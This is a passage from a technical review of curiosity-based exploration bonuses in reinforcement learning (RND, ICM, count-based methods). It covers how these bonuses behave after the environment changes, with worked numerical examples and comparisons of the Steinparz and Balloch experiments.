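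They also compared the methods on a "diabolical lock", a chain of 100 columns in which one of ten actions leads onward and the other nine drop the agent into a dead-end row for the rest of the episode. After 20 million frames, RND had got as far as column 46 on average, while their method had reached the last column in all ten runs. The lock also has noisy observations and misleading rewards, so this gap cannot be attributed to ignoring transitions alone.

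Moving the prize from the red ball to the green one should not affect RND's bonus directly, for the same reason as with ICM.

If static covers part of the camera picture, every observation is new in its details, and the bonus may rise everywhere. This need not trap the agent. Burda and colleagues count future bonuses even past the end of a game, so an equal extra bonus at every step favours no action over another. The extra bonus could still make a new room harder to pick out, because the room's own bonus would be a smaller share of the total. If the static were stronger in one place, the agent would have a reason to stay there.

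A new button that shows random pictures should attract an RND agent at first. The attraction should fade if the pictures come from a small fixed set, but may last if new ones keep appearing. ICM can keep rewarding the button in both cases.

### How far RND resembles counting visits

Counting visits is the simplest way to measure novelty. If there are few states, an agent can count its visits to each, $n$, and use $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the bonus, which is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. In a game with images, most observations occur only once, so researchers use pseudo-counts, estimates that also count visits to similar observations. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) describes a version based on a model that assigns a probability to each observation. The pseudo-count is 1 if one more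 training step on an observation doubles its probability, and 100 if the step raises it by only 1%.

RND's bonus also tends to fall with repeated visits, which is why papers often group the two together. Consistent with this, Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

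RND has no fixed relation between visits and bonus, because the bonus depends on how much the predictor has trained, which the researcher chooses. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of parallel games, they discarded more of the predictor's training data so that the bonus would not fade faster. With 1,024 games, the predictor trained on about 3% of the observations. A hundred visits would then leave a larger bonus than if all the data were kept.

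*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) changes the prediction task so that the network's output can be used to estimate a count. At each visit, the Coin Flip Network receives a new label of random +1s and −1s. Because the labels keep changing, the network minimises its error by outputting their average. The average of $n$ coin flips has an expected square of $1/n$, so after four visits the squared output is about 1/4, and its square root gives the count bonus of 1/2. RND's label is the same at every visit, so with enough training a single visit could bring the bonus to zero.

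They then compared the bonuses with true visit counts in a 42 × 42 grid world after 100,000 steps. The Coin Flip Network's bonus closely matched $1/\sqrt{n}$. RND's bonus followed the general trend but with much more scatter, so cells with the same number of visits could have quite different bonuses. It also fell more steeply than $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the most visited cells.

The bonuses are uneven even before training starts. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the networks are linear and their weights are drawn independently around zero, the expected starting bonus is proportional to the squared length of the input. An observation with pixel values twice as large as another's therefore starts with four times the bonus, even if both are equally new. The paper's method uses several fixed target networks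 and picks one at random for each visit, so that visit counts can be recovered, as in the Coin Flip Network. After training, the mismatch with $1/\sqrt{n}$ (measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions) averaged 0.048 for this method and 0.095 for RND, though the spreads overlapped. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) also draws the target's output at random, from a normal distribution. The analysis relies on different states having independent targets, though according to the paper this may not hold for similar states.

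More accurate counting does not always produce a better agent. Lobel and colleagues' method beat RND on six of nine robot-arm tasks and on four of five others, but the two performed similarly in the grid world and in the standard version of *Montezuma's Revenge*. RND did worse than their method as transitions became more random. This fits the theory, since count bonuses have guarantees in small random environments and RND has none. Ali Taïga and colleagues compared pseudo-counts, ICM and RND using the same learning algorithm and 200 million frames for each. An older pseudo-count method matched the newer bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*. On most of the easier games, it did worse than simple random exploration, while RND and ICM did about as well as random exploration. They used only RND's bonus formula, without the original paper's other techniques.

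Exact counting would also handle the endless television badly. Every image of static would be a new state with a count of one, so the agent would receive the full bonus at every step. RND can do better because its predictor may learn something that applies to all static.

Counting visits to states helps no more than RND does with the changed lever, because a count also records where the agent has been and not what its actions did there. But a count can only increase, so the bonus for a state never rises again. RND's bonus can rise again even for an old observation, because the predictor uses the same weights for every observation, and training on new ones can make it less accurate on those it had already learned.

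## What happens to the bonus after a change

Most of the rise in the bonus after a change occurs because the networks learned to predict the old environment and make large errors on the new one. Forgetting can also raise the bonus for old observations. Neither ICM nor RND has a component that detects change. The agent returns to rooms that have become unfamiliar for the same reason it explored unfamiliar rooms at the start of training, which is that prediction errors there earn it a larger bonus.

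### Why exploration resumes

In the imaginary maze, the ICM agent no longer gets a bonus for pulling the lever. If the lever's effect reverses, the bonus stays the same until the agent next pulls the lever, by chance or on its way to something else. That pull brings a large bonus, and training then makes the actions that led to it more likely. Training also raises the estimated value of places on the way to the lever, so the agent starts to return from farther away. Each return gives the forward model another example of the new outcome to train on, so its error and the bonus shrink, and eventually the bonus no longer draws the agent back. The sequence is the same with RND, except that it starts with an unfamiliar observation, such as a repainted wall.

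The policy has to learn to collect the bonus before the predictor learns to remove it. When Burda and colleagues ran more games in parallel, they limited the predictor's training data to keep it from learning faster. They expected the extra games to help the policy adapt to short-lived bonuses, and a faster predictor could have cancelled that benefit. With the predictor's pace held steady, agents with more parallel games earned higher scores after a similar number of updates. After a change in the environment, a predictor that relearns very quickly could likewise erase the bonus before the policy responds to it.

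### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that pulling the lever moves a dial, and a predictor forecasts the reading. After each pull, the predictor moves its forecast 10% of the way to the value it has just seen. The readings vary at random around a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared error is

$$E = (\mu - m)^2 + \sigma^2$$

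where μ is the mean reading, m is the forecast and σ is the standard deviation. The first term is learnable error and the second is irreducible noise. Once the forecast has settled at 0, the expected error is 0.5² = 0.25. (In reality the forecast would jitter slightly after each pull, which would add about 5% to the noise term. The example ignores this.)

Now suppose the mean moves to 3. The forecast is still 0, so the expected error jumps to 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. Each update leaves 90% of the gap, and therefore 81% of the squared gap, so after $n$ updates the expected error is

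$$E_n = 9 \times 0.81^n + 0.25$$

Suppose instead that the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation rises to 3. The forecast is already as good as it can be, and the expected error is 9 from then on.

| Updates since the change | Mean moves to 3 | Standard deviation rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.25 | 9 |
| 5 | 3.39 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 9 |
| 22 | 0.34 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 9 |

The first errors don't show which of the two changes occurred, because the average squared error is nearly the same in both cases and a single squared error of 9 is plausible in either. A series of readings would soon show the difference, because they cluster around 3 in one case and scatter on both sides of 0 in the other. But the bonus is just the latest squared error, and squaring removes the sign. Aleatoric mapping agents (AMA), learning progress monitoring (LPM) and ensemble disagreement each use extra information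 to try to separate the two cases.

The two changes also differ in how much total bonus they can add. If every pull brings one update, the shifted mean adds at most 9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 47, however long the agent stays. The extra noise adds 8.75 on every pull, so its total passes 47 on the sixth pull and keeps growing for as long as the agent stays.

Repeated shifts fall between these cases. If the mean switches between 0 and 3 every 22 updates, the predictor nearly catches up before each switch. The expected error still averages about 2 over the long run, eight times its original level, even though the predictor can learn each individual shift.

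A predictor that has nothing left to learn can still produce a bonus for noise, as the right-hand column shows. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a stronger version of this for a small imaginary machine. At startup the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether an alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display that shows partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so playing teaches it nothing. Yet if the reward is the surprise of each observation, every optimal policy skips the inspection, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. The proof concerns ideal forecasts rather than trained networks, so poor training cannot explain the result.

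### Scaling the inputs

In practice, ICM and RND rescale both the pixels they feed to their networks and the prediction errors they use as the bonus. How they do this affects how long a renewed bonus lasts.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues ran a random agent for 10,000 steps, calculated the mean and standard deviation of its observations, and used those two figures for the rest of training. For RND, they also began with a random agent but updated each pixel's mean and standard deviation after every batch. They subtracted the mean, divided by the standard deviation, and cut off values beyond −5 and 5. They considered scaling crucial for RND because the target network's weights are frozen and cannot adjust to the inputs. If the inputs are badly scaled, the target network's output might hardly vary between observations.

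When part of the environment changes, updating the scale also changes the scaled values of the parts that stayed the same. Suppose one pixel has had an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and someone paints the wall in half of the maze so that the pixel's brightness there is about 200. At first, the new brightness scales to 10, which the cut-off reduces to 5. Once half of all the data come from painted walls, the mean is 150 and the standard deviation about 51. A painted wall then scales to about 1, and an unpainted wall, which used to scale to 0, scales to about −1.

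The target network therefore receives a new input for an unchanged wall. Its weights are the same, but its output changes, and the predictor may be wrong about that wall again. RND avoids ICM's drifting features only to the extent that its input scaling has settled. The new scaling also makes small differences harder to detect, because a 10-point difference in brightness now counts as about 0.2 instead of 1. Fixed scaling avoids both problems, but a large change in lighting can then leave the inputs permanently far outside their usual range.

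### Scaling the bonus

The size of prediction errors varies between environments and over the course of training, which makes it hard to choose a weight for the bonus. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) tried fixed multipliers of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and none worked well, because the size of the bonus kept changing.

Both 2018 papers by Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, which is the discounted sum of bonuses. The RND paper does not specify whether the estimate weights all of training equally or gives more weight to recent data. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) rewards errors in predicting learned features of future observations and uses an exponential moving average, which gives the most weight to recent batches.

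The choice of weighting matters a good deal after a change. Suppose the bonuses have had a standard deviation of 1 for a million steps, and after a change it is 10. Another 10,000 steps later, an estimate that weights all steps equally has risen only to about 1.4, so dividing by it turns a raw bonus of 10 into about 7. A moving average of the variance that keeps 99% of its old value after every 100 steps gives an estimate of about 8, which turns the same raw bonus into about 1.3. (This ignores the change in the average bonus.) Equal weighting therefore still preserves most of the rise, while recent weighting soon removes most of it relative to the extrinsic reward, whether a new rule or new noise caused it.

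Recent weighting can also restore the scaled bonus after the agent has learned its environment well. If all errors shrink to a tenth of their original size, the estimated spread eventually does too, and the bonus returns to its earlier level. The agent can then keep exploring in a world that hasn't changed. A scaled bonus that stays high is therefore weak evidence that the agent is still meeting anything new, and researchers need the raw error to check.

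A further rescaling has a similar effect when curiosity is the only reward. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues rescaled the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An advantage estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour. After this rescaling, it matters little whether all bonuses are large or all are small, because only the differences between them affect the policy.

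### Subtracting the mean

Some later papers also subtract the average bonus before dividing. *DEIR* (2023) uses the formula

$$r' = \frac{r_{int} - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are moving averages of the bonus and its spread that keep 90% of their old value at each update. The paper attributes this to RND, but the original RND paper only divides. Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, a study of exploration in a driving simulator, also subtract a moving mean from both the ICM and the RND bonus. An experiment with "RND" may therefore use a bonus that responds to change differently from the original.

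If a change raises the error by the same amount everywhere, subtracting the mean cancels the rise once the moving average catches up. This helps when static covers the whole maze, but it doesn't help when a learnable change affects every room. Noise in one place still stands out because its error stays above the average.

Subtraction also makes the reward negative in places with below-average error. If an episode can end early, an agent may learn to end it to avoid further negative rewards, as Burda and colleagues point out in the large-scale study.

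Guo and colleagues subtract the mean from the scaled errors and set any negative rewards to zero. Suppose three places have scaled errors of 0.5, 1 and 4.5. Their mean is 2, so only the third place gives a bonus, of 2.5. Once the agent has learned the third place and its error has dropped to 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the second place starts to give a bonus of 0.4. The agent therefore deals with the largest errors first and turns to smaller ones later. But if the third place is a noisy television, its error never drops, and the other two places may never give a bonus. Removing this step made little difference on ten Atari games that are hard to explore.

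Such details can decide whether a method works at all. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a shared library of curiosity methods and compares its results with earlier published ones. In a small grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door, RND's success rate rose from 0% in earlier work to 82% with the library, and ICM's rose from 20% to 83%. Several settings differed, so the comparison does not show which of them mattered most.

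### Bonus weights that shrink on a schedule

Yuan and colleagues give a formula for gradually reducing the weight of the bonus:

$$\beta_t = \beta_0 (1 - \kappa)^t$$

where κ is the decay rate. If the weight starts at 1 and κ is one in a million, it falls to 0.37 after a million steps and to 0.0067 after five million. Suppose the dial's mean shifts at that point. The raw error jumps to 9.25, but the weighted bonus is only 0.06, less than the 0.25 that the agent received for ordinary noise when training began.

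Neither original method depends on such a schedule. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that most curiosity methods, including ICM, use a fixed weight that researchers tune by hand. The RND paper used weights of 1 for the bonus and 2 for the extrinsic reward throughout. A bonus that fades only through learning can return at full strength after a change. However, noise can keep such a bonus high, and Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus can pull the policy away from the best solution to the task.

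An agent can increase exploration in response to its performance instead of on a fixed schedule. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, trained robots without regularly returning them to a starting position. The robots often got stuck and explored little. Making the policy more random whenever performance stagnated or got worse restored much of the lost learning. The study did not use ICM or RND or change the environment, but the same trigger could raise the weight of a bonus after a change that hurts performance. It would miss a change that only made a better option available.

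### Bonuses and values that go out of date

The original RND agent trains on each batch of experience immediately and then discards it, so it doesn't use any bonus for long. Many other reinforcement learning algorithms store transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, sometimes long after the agent collected them. A bonus stored with a transition can then be badly out of date. In the dial example, a bonus of 9.25 recorded just after the shift is 27 times too large after 22 updates.

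*Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2025) recalculates the exploration reward each time the agent trains on a stored transition. That reward is the error in the agent's estimate of future reward, but an ICM or RND reward can be recalculated the same way.

Recalculating the bonus does not solve every problem after a change, because the stored outcomes are also out of date. Once the dial's predictor has learned to forecast 3, a stored reading from before the shift, when the mean was 0, has an expected squared error of 9.25. In training, the agent would then receive a large bonus for an outcome that the lever no longer produces. Discarding old transitions would prevent this, but it would also discard the information in them that is still true.

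Even a correct bonus can leave the agent's value estimates out of date. These estimates predict the total reward that will follow from each state or action. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that the bonus for a new area persists in them after the novelty has gone. An agent may therefore keep returning to the lever after the bonus has faded, until enough visits with less reward than predicted have lowered the estimate.

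One remedy is to give the agent information about how the bonus is changing. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) adds the statistics behind the bonus, such as visit counts, to the agent's input, so that the same input always gets the same bonus. This improved exploration with several count-based and related bonuses. Griesbach and D'Eramo similarly add a short summary of the network whose errors determine the agent's reward.

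The RND paper uses separate value estimates for the bonus and the extrinsic reward, partly because the bonus changes over time and the extrinsic reward does not. Burda and colleagues expected this separation to help by itself, but a single estimate did slightly better when they treated both rewards the same way.

### When networks lose the ability to learn

The account of renewed exploration assumes that the networks can still learn when the environment changes. After long training they may learn more slowly, a problem called loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network. The exact cause is unknown, but inactive neurons and growing weights often accompany the problem.

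*Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated ant walked on ground whose friction kept changing. The agent adjusted its gait at first, but became less able to over long training. It was trained with PPO, the algorithm that Burda and colleagues used for RND.

Plasticity loss can prolong the bonus or weaken the agent's response to it, depending on which network it affects. If the predictor learns too slowly, its error stays high after a learnable change, as it would with noise. In the dial example, a predictor that moves 1% of the way to each new value, instead of 10%, still has an expected error of about 6 after 22 updates and needs about 230 updates to reach 0.34. If the policy or the value estimates have lost plasticity, the bonus may rise and fall as it should while the agent's behaviour hardly changes.

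*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that plasticity fell most in the very early stages of training, and that noisy observations made it fall further. Static that an agent saw early on could therefore weaken its response to a learnable change much later. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the randomness of the policy also significantly affected how much plasticity PPO agents lost in tasks with continuous actions.

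### DEVOTE and soft resets

The most direct evidence that exploration depends on plasticity comes from DEVOTE, a method published by Diaz-Bone and colleagues in September 2026. Its RND-like novelty signal, described earlier, stays large in unfamiliar places. A separate network, the exploration critic, estimates how much novelty the agent can reach from each state, and an exploration policy follows that estimate. The critic and the policy both have to keep changing, because each visit makes one place less novel and the remaining novelty is elsewhere.

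To preserve plasticity, DEVOTE applies "soft resets" to the exploration critic and the exploration policy. At fixed intervals, it blends their weights θ with fresh random weights θ₀:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta_0$$

With λ = 0.5, mixing a weight of 0.8 with a fresh value of 0.2 gives 0.5. This mixing does not change the network that estimates the value of the task, so the agent keeps what it has learned about the extrinsic reward.

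Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the resets in a U-shaped maze with no extrinsic reward. They trained agents for four million steps, applied a reset every 50,000 steps, and compared five strengths from λ = 0 (no reset) to 0.75, with five runs of each. Stronger resets substantially increased the share of the maze that the agent visited. Without resets, more neurons in the exploration policy became dormant and exploration eventually stalled. They counted a neuron as dormant if its average activity was at most 5% of its layer's average.

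Maps from individual runs show that agents with and without resets had both explored the area around the start after 250,000 steps. By 500,000 steps, the agent with resets (λ = 0.5) had moved into the other corridor, while the one without had stayed in the part it already knew, although unvisited areas remained. Dormant neurons only partly explain this, because a moderate reset could remove nearly all of them and still leave the agent exploring too little.

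The maze never changed in this experiment, but the agent used up the novelty in one corridor and had to look for it in the other. An agent in a changed environment similarly has to abandon a settled routine and follow a bonus to a new place, so the result probably carries over to some extent. However, the resets weren't applied to the network that produces the novelty signal, so the experiment doesn't test whether resets would help a predictor that has become slow to relearn.

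Diaz-Bone and colleagues also compared DEVOTE with RND, using the same underlying learning algorithm for both. They tested three environments without extrinsic reward, and DEVOTE covered more than RND in two of them, a spiral maze and a task with a simulated running animal. RND failed in the spiral maze but did better than an agent with no novelty bonus in the other two. In a task with extrinsic reward, where a simulated ant had to get around a wall, RND was the only older method to reach the goal.

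DEVOTE differs from RND in more than its resets, so its lead over RND does not show how much the resets help. Removing one component at a time gives a better idea of their effect. In the spiral maze, where the unexplored area keeps moving as the agent advances, the resets mattered more than any other component. They mattered less in the running task, where the main difficulty was producing a useful novelty signal in the first place.

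## Experiments in which the environment changes

In two studies, researchers changed an environment while agents with ICM or RND were still learning in it. Steinparz and colleagues found that both bonuses helped agents recover. Balloch (2024) found in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* that RND often helped and ICM mostly did not. In a third study, Khanzada and Kwon tested driving agents in an unfamiliar town, but with the agents' learning switched off.

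### Swapped colours and reversed rewards

Steinparz and colleagues used Jelly Bean World, an endless grid world that never resets. The agent sees an 11 × 11 picture centred on itself. It earns 1 for walking over a green item and loses 1 for walking over a red one, and both kinds are easy to reach. The agents learned with PPO, the algorithm behind the original RND agent, usually for two million steps and in five runs per method. Their reward was a weighted sum:

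$$r = \alpha \, r_{obs} + \beta \, r_{rew} + (1 - \alpha - \beta) \, r_{ext}$$

Here $r_{obs}$ is ICM's bonus and $r_{rew}$ is the error of the extra network that predicts the extrinsic reward. The experiments with changes in the observations used α = 0.85 and β = 0, which switched the second bonus off.

Plain PPO could easily learn the task with either colour scheme, or with the picture either way up, as long as nothing changed. Rotating the picture every 500,000 steps did limited harm to its performance. Swapping the colours made its reward collapse, and the reward recovered only when the original colours returned. The recovery was immediate, so the agent still remembered the old task but had failed to learn the new one. With ICM, the agent adapted to the swapped colours, and it earned significantly more than plain PPO after both the colour swaps (p = 3.44 × 10⁻¹²) and the rotations (p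 = 4.44 × 10⁻⁹).

Those p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Steinparz and colleagues calculated them from every tenth average reward after the first change. Successive averages from the same run tend to be similar, so the data from the five runs contain far less information than the same number of independent data points would. The learning curves are better evidence, since plain PPO failed for as long as the new colours lasted and the ICM agent did not. In a longer test with a single colour swap, the ICM agent eventually recovered its earlier performance in full.

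The bonus had to be about as large as the extrinsic reward to help the ICM agent, but its exact weight was not critical. With α at 0.5, the extrinsic part of the reward was about 15 times as large as the bonus, and the agent did no better than plain PPO. With α at 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95, the ratio fell to between roughly 2.6 and 0.8 (for example, 15 × 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 2.6), and the agent recovered about equally well each time.

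When Steinparz and colleagues abruptly reversed the items' values, the ICM agent again beat plain PPO, whether the reversals came every million steps or every 100,000. When the values changed gradually, plain PPO already scored close to the maximum, and ICM added little. The researchers attribute the gain after abrupt reversals to the network that predicts rewards, which quickly learned the new values, so this result does not show that ordinary ICM, which lacks such a network, responds to a new reward rule.

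An entropy bonus is a simpler way to keep an agent exploring. It rewards the policy for choosing actions more randomly. The plain PPO agents had none. Adding one with a weight of 0.01 helped as much as ICM after rotations. After colour swaps it helped, but less than ICM. After abrupt reward reversals it made no significant difference. Steinparz and colleagues suggest that a rotated picture preserves most of what the agent needs to know, so any kind of exploration is enough. After a reward reversal, the agent still knows how to collect items and only has to change which ones it collects, and acting more randomly does not help with that.

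They also replaced ICM with RND and with two related methods, RIDE and NovelD, using eight runs each. RIDE builds on ICM and NovelD on RND, and both also count visits within an episode. Jelly Bean World has no episodes, so the researchers restarted the counts every 2,048 steps. All three methods beat plain PPO after colour swaps, rotations and abrupt reward reversals, and did about as well as ICM. RND was the only method that also beat plain PPO after gradual reversals. The reason is unclear, because a reward reversal doesn't change the pictures that RND receives.

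The last test used CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Plain PPO coped with changes in the strength of the push. Steinparz and colleagues then made the change much harder by reversing the direction of every push and doubling the pole's length and the cart's mass. Plain PPO could not recover, but an agent with ICM and the reward-predicting network could. That agent received both bonuses, each with a weight of 0.15, so the test does not show whether ICM alone would have been enough.

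Some dramatic changes were easier to recover from. Plain PPO recovered from a milder swap, in which green items and the white background exchanged colours, and it recovered faster when the picture also rotated. Steinparz and colleagues had not expected the faster recovery and left the explanation to later work.

They also tested DQN, an algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience and explores by sometimes acting at random. Its share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% early in training, and it failed after the rewards changed. It recovered from abrupt reversals when they restarted the random exploration at the exact moment of each change and stored less past experience. This required knowing when each change would happen, whereas ICM's error jumped at the changes without that information.

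These tests all measured reward, not how much of the world the agent visited, and none of the changes added noise. The results show that a revived bonus can help an agent relearn a task, but no test included a change that the agent would have done better to ignore.

### New rules for an agent that has mastered its task

Balloch's experiments grew out of an earlier argument that an agent should never stop exploring, even after it has mastered its task, because the environment may change at any time. Balloch, Kim and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *The Role of Exploration for Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They also warned that researchers usually have to tune a bonus to the size of the first task's reward, and that this tuning may not suit the next task.

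Balloch compared eleven agents: plain PPO, and PPO with each of ten exploration methods. The researchers removed any schedule that reduces an exploration bonus over time. They trained each agent long enough for most runs to master the first version of the task, then changed a rule without warning. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) reports the same experiments with more detail on the settings.

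Four of the five changes are in small grid worlds, with ten runs per method. In one, the agent has to fetch a key to open a door, and the change is that the door needs a different key. In a second, safe lava becomes deadly, and in a third, deadly lava becomes safe. In the fourth, deadly lava replaces harmless walls. The fifth change, with five runs per method, lengthens the thighs of a simulated two-legged walker from 0.15 to 0.3 metres.

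The main measure was the number of steps an agent took after the change to reach 95% of the best performance on the new version. The table gives the average, in millions of steps, for only the runs that mastered both versions. The percentage is the share of runs that mastered the new version after mastering the old one.

| Change | Plain PPO | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 1.50 (100%) | 1.57 (89%) | 1.23 (100%) |
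| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2.56 (60%) | 7.58 (30%) | 4.64 (30%) |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 0.02 (100%) | 0.02 (88%) | 0.02 (71%) |
| Deadly lava replaces walls | 0.65 (100%) | 0.77 (100%) | 0.53 (100%) |
| The walker's thighs get longer | 3.40 (100%) | 4.18 (100%) | 2.81 (100%) |

RND adapted faster than ICM after four changes and tied with it after the fifth. ICM was also slower than plain PPO after the same four, so its bonus seems to have slowed adaptation on balance. But runs of the same method varied widely. A rough calculation from the reported spreads puts each of the four gaps between ICM and RND at about one and a half times its standard error. Chance could explain any one of these gaps, but it is less likely to explain four in the same direction.

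Counting only the successful runs can make an unreliable method look good. When safe lava became deadly, RE3, which rewards the agent for reaching a wide variety of states, was the fastest method on average at 0.90 million steps, but only two runs in ten succeeded. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the policy network's weights, took slightly longer (0.96 million) and succeeded in eight runs in ten. The averages for ICM and RND on this task are based on about three runs each. ICM's figure of 7.58 million steps is also inconsistent with the training length, since *Is Exploration All You Need?* lists only 5 million steps after this change.

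The figures for lava that becomes safe mean very little. The agents updated their policies every 10,240 steps, so an average of about 20,500 steps is only two updates. The old route around the lava still worked, and an agent that kept using it probably scored close enough to the best to pass the 95% mark almost immediately. Balloch reports that ICM often failed to find the shortcut across the lava, even though its figure in the table ties for the best.

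A second measure avoids part of this problem by including runs that never adapted. It averages the final reward on the old version and the mean reward during a fixed period on the new one:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \left( \text{final reward before} + \text{mean reward after} \right)$$

RND scored higher than ICM on all five tasks by this measure (for example, 0.81 against 0.73 when the key changed). ICM scored lower than plain PPO in the four grid worlds, but higher with the walker (725 against 650). RND therefore did better than ICM on both measures, but the evidence that ICM is worse than no bonus is weaker for the walker.

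ICM did not have this disadvantage before the change. It mastered the original door task in 2.12 million steps on average, compared with 2.41 million for RND and 2.56 million for plain PPO. *ARM-FM* (2025) also found that ICM did better than RND and ensemble disagreement on unchanged tasks with keys and doors. It used versions from RLeXplore, the library that Balloch built on. A method's rank in a fixed environment is evidently a poor predictor of its rank after a change.

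### Did ICM filter out the change?

Balloch attributes ICM's poor results to its inverse-model filter. ICM rewards surprises that result from the agent's own actions, so it might ignore the change in the environment, which the agent did not cause.

The problem with this explanation is that the agent discovers most of these changes through its own actions. The agent didn't change the lock, but it discovers the change when the old key doesn't open the door. ICM is best at detecting this kind of surprise, which is like the reversed lever in the imaginary maze. The walker's longer thighs should also cause errors at nearly every step, because every movement has a slightly different result.

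Another reason ICM may not detect that lava has become deadly is that stepping on it ends the episode, and ICM predicts the features of the next observation, not whether the episode will end. RND does not predict this either, and its success rate on this task was just as low. When deadly lava becomes safe, neither method can react until the agent steps on the lava, which the agent has learned not to do.

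Balloch's explanation is most plausible when lava replaces the walls, because the scene then looks different whatever the agent does. Even then, the filter may not remove much. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that turning on the spot is one of the easiest actions for an inverse model to identify if the features retain the visible layout. Training therefore favors features that keep the layout, including walls.

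The same paper suggests a different reason for ICM's poor results. In environments with several rooms, ICM kept giving a large share of its bonus for turning, and its agents turned more and moved forward less than agents with the paper's own version of the bonus. In the smallest environment, where exploration was easy, ICM ended slightly below plain PPO. If Balloch's agents behaved similarly, the bonus would have slowed them down after a change even if the filter had removed nothing.

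Another possibility is that ICM's bonus responded to the new lock but encouraged the wrong behaviour. The agent gets a bonus for using the old key, so it is rewarded for trying that key again until the forward model has learned that it no longer works. It gets no such bonus for using the new key at the door until it tries it there, and by then it has already found the solution. RND gives little bonus for a shut door, which is familiar, but it may give more for rare observations, such as being at the door with the previously useless key, and that would lead the agent towards the solution. This explanation fits the results, but it is a conjecture, and testing it would require a record of where each agent received its bonuses.

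Even if the filter does not hide the change, it could make a learnable rule look like noise. To recognise the action "pick up", the inverse model needs features that show that the agent now has a key, but not the key's colour. If the features leave out the colour, the forward model cannot distinguish the working key from the useless one. The door then appears to open at random, and the prediction error persists for as long as the agent keeps trying both keys.

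### Why ICM helped in one study and not in the other

The two studies agree fairly well about RND and disagree mainly about ICM. They differ in several ways that could each affect the result.

Plain PPO left much more room for improvement in Steinparz and colleagues' tests than in Balloch's. In Steinparz's tests, ICM helped most where plain PPO was stuck, as after the colour swap, and hardly at all where plain PPO was already doing well, as with gradual reward changes. In Balloch's experiments, plain PPO adapted in every run after four of the five changes, so a bonus could at best speed up adaptation, and it could also distract the agent. After the fifth change, which made lava deadly, plain PPO failed in four runs out of ten and ICM did even worse.

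Balloch's plain PPO also had an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, while Steinparz and colleagues' had none. When Steinparz and colleagues tested PPO with an entropy bonus of this weight, it matched ICM after rotations and made up part of the difference after colour swaps. ICM would therefore have shown less benefit in their main results if they had compared it with Balloch's baseline.

The two studies also chose the weight of the curiosity bonus differently. Steinparz and colleagues measured both rewards in a preliminary experiment and made them similar in size. Balloch chose the weights that helped agents learn unchanged grid worlds fastest, which gave ICM a weight below 0.001. If ICM's bonus averaged 1 per step before weighting, 100 steps would add less than 0.1, compared with nearly 1 for reaching the goal. The real average could be quite different, so this does not prove that the bonus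 was too small. But the best weight for learning the first task may not be the best for relearning it. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that performance depends heavily on this weight and that the best value varies across environments and phases of training.

The changes were also very different. A colour swap alters everything the agent sees, so the errors are large everywhere. In Jelly Bean World, an agent that starts moving soon walks over an item and learns something about its value. A new lock affects one object, and the agent gets no reward until it has found the right key, opened the door and reached the goal. *RIDE* (2020) found that the ICM and RND bonuses fell to very low values early in training in similar grid worlds. Once the bonuses are that low, the agent depends on new errors to revive its exploration, and a new lock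 produces few of them.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The best evidence is Steinparz and colleagues' test of the weights, in which lowering α from 0.85 to 0.5 eliminated ICM's benefit with the same agent, world and change. A badly chosen weight could therefore produce a result like Balloch's even if nothing was wrong with ICM's features. But it could not easily explain why ICM was slower than plain PPO, since a bonus that is too small should make no difference. A bonus that rewards the wrong behaviour, such as turning on the spot, would explain that better.

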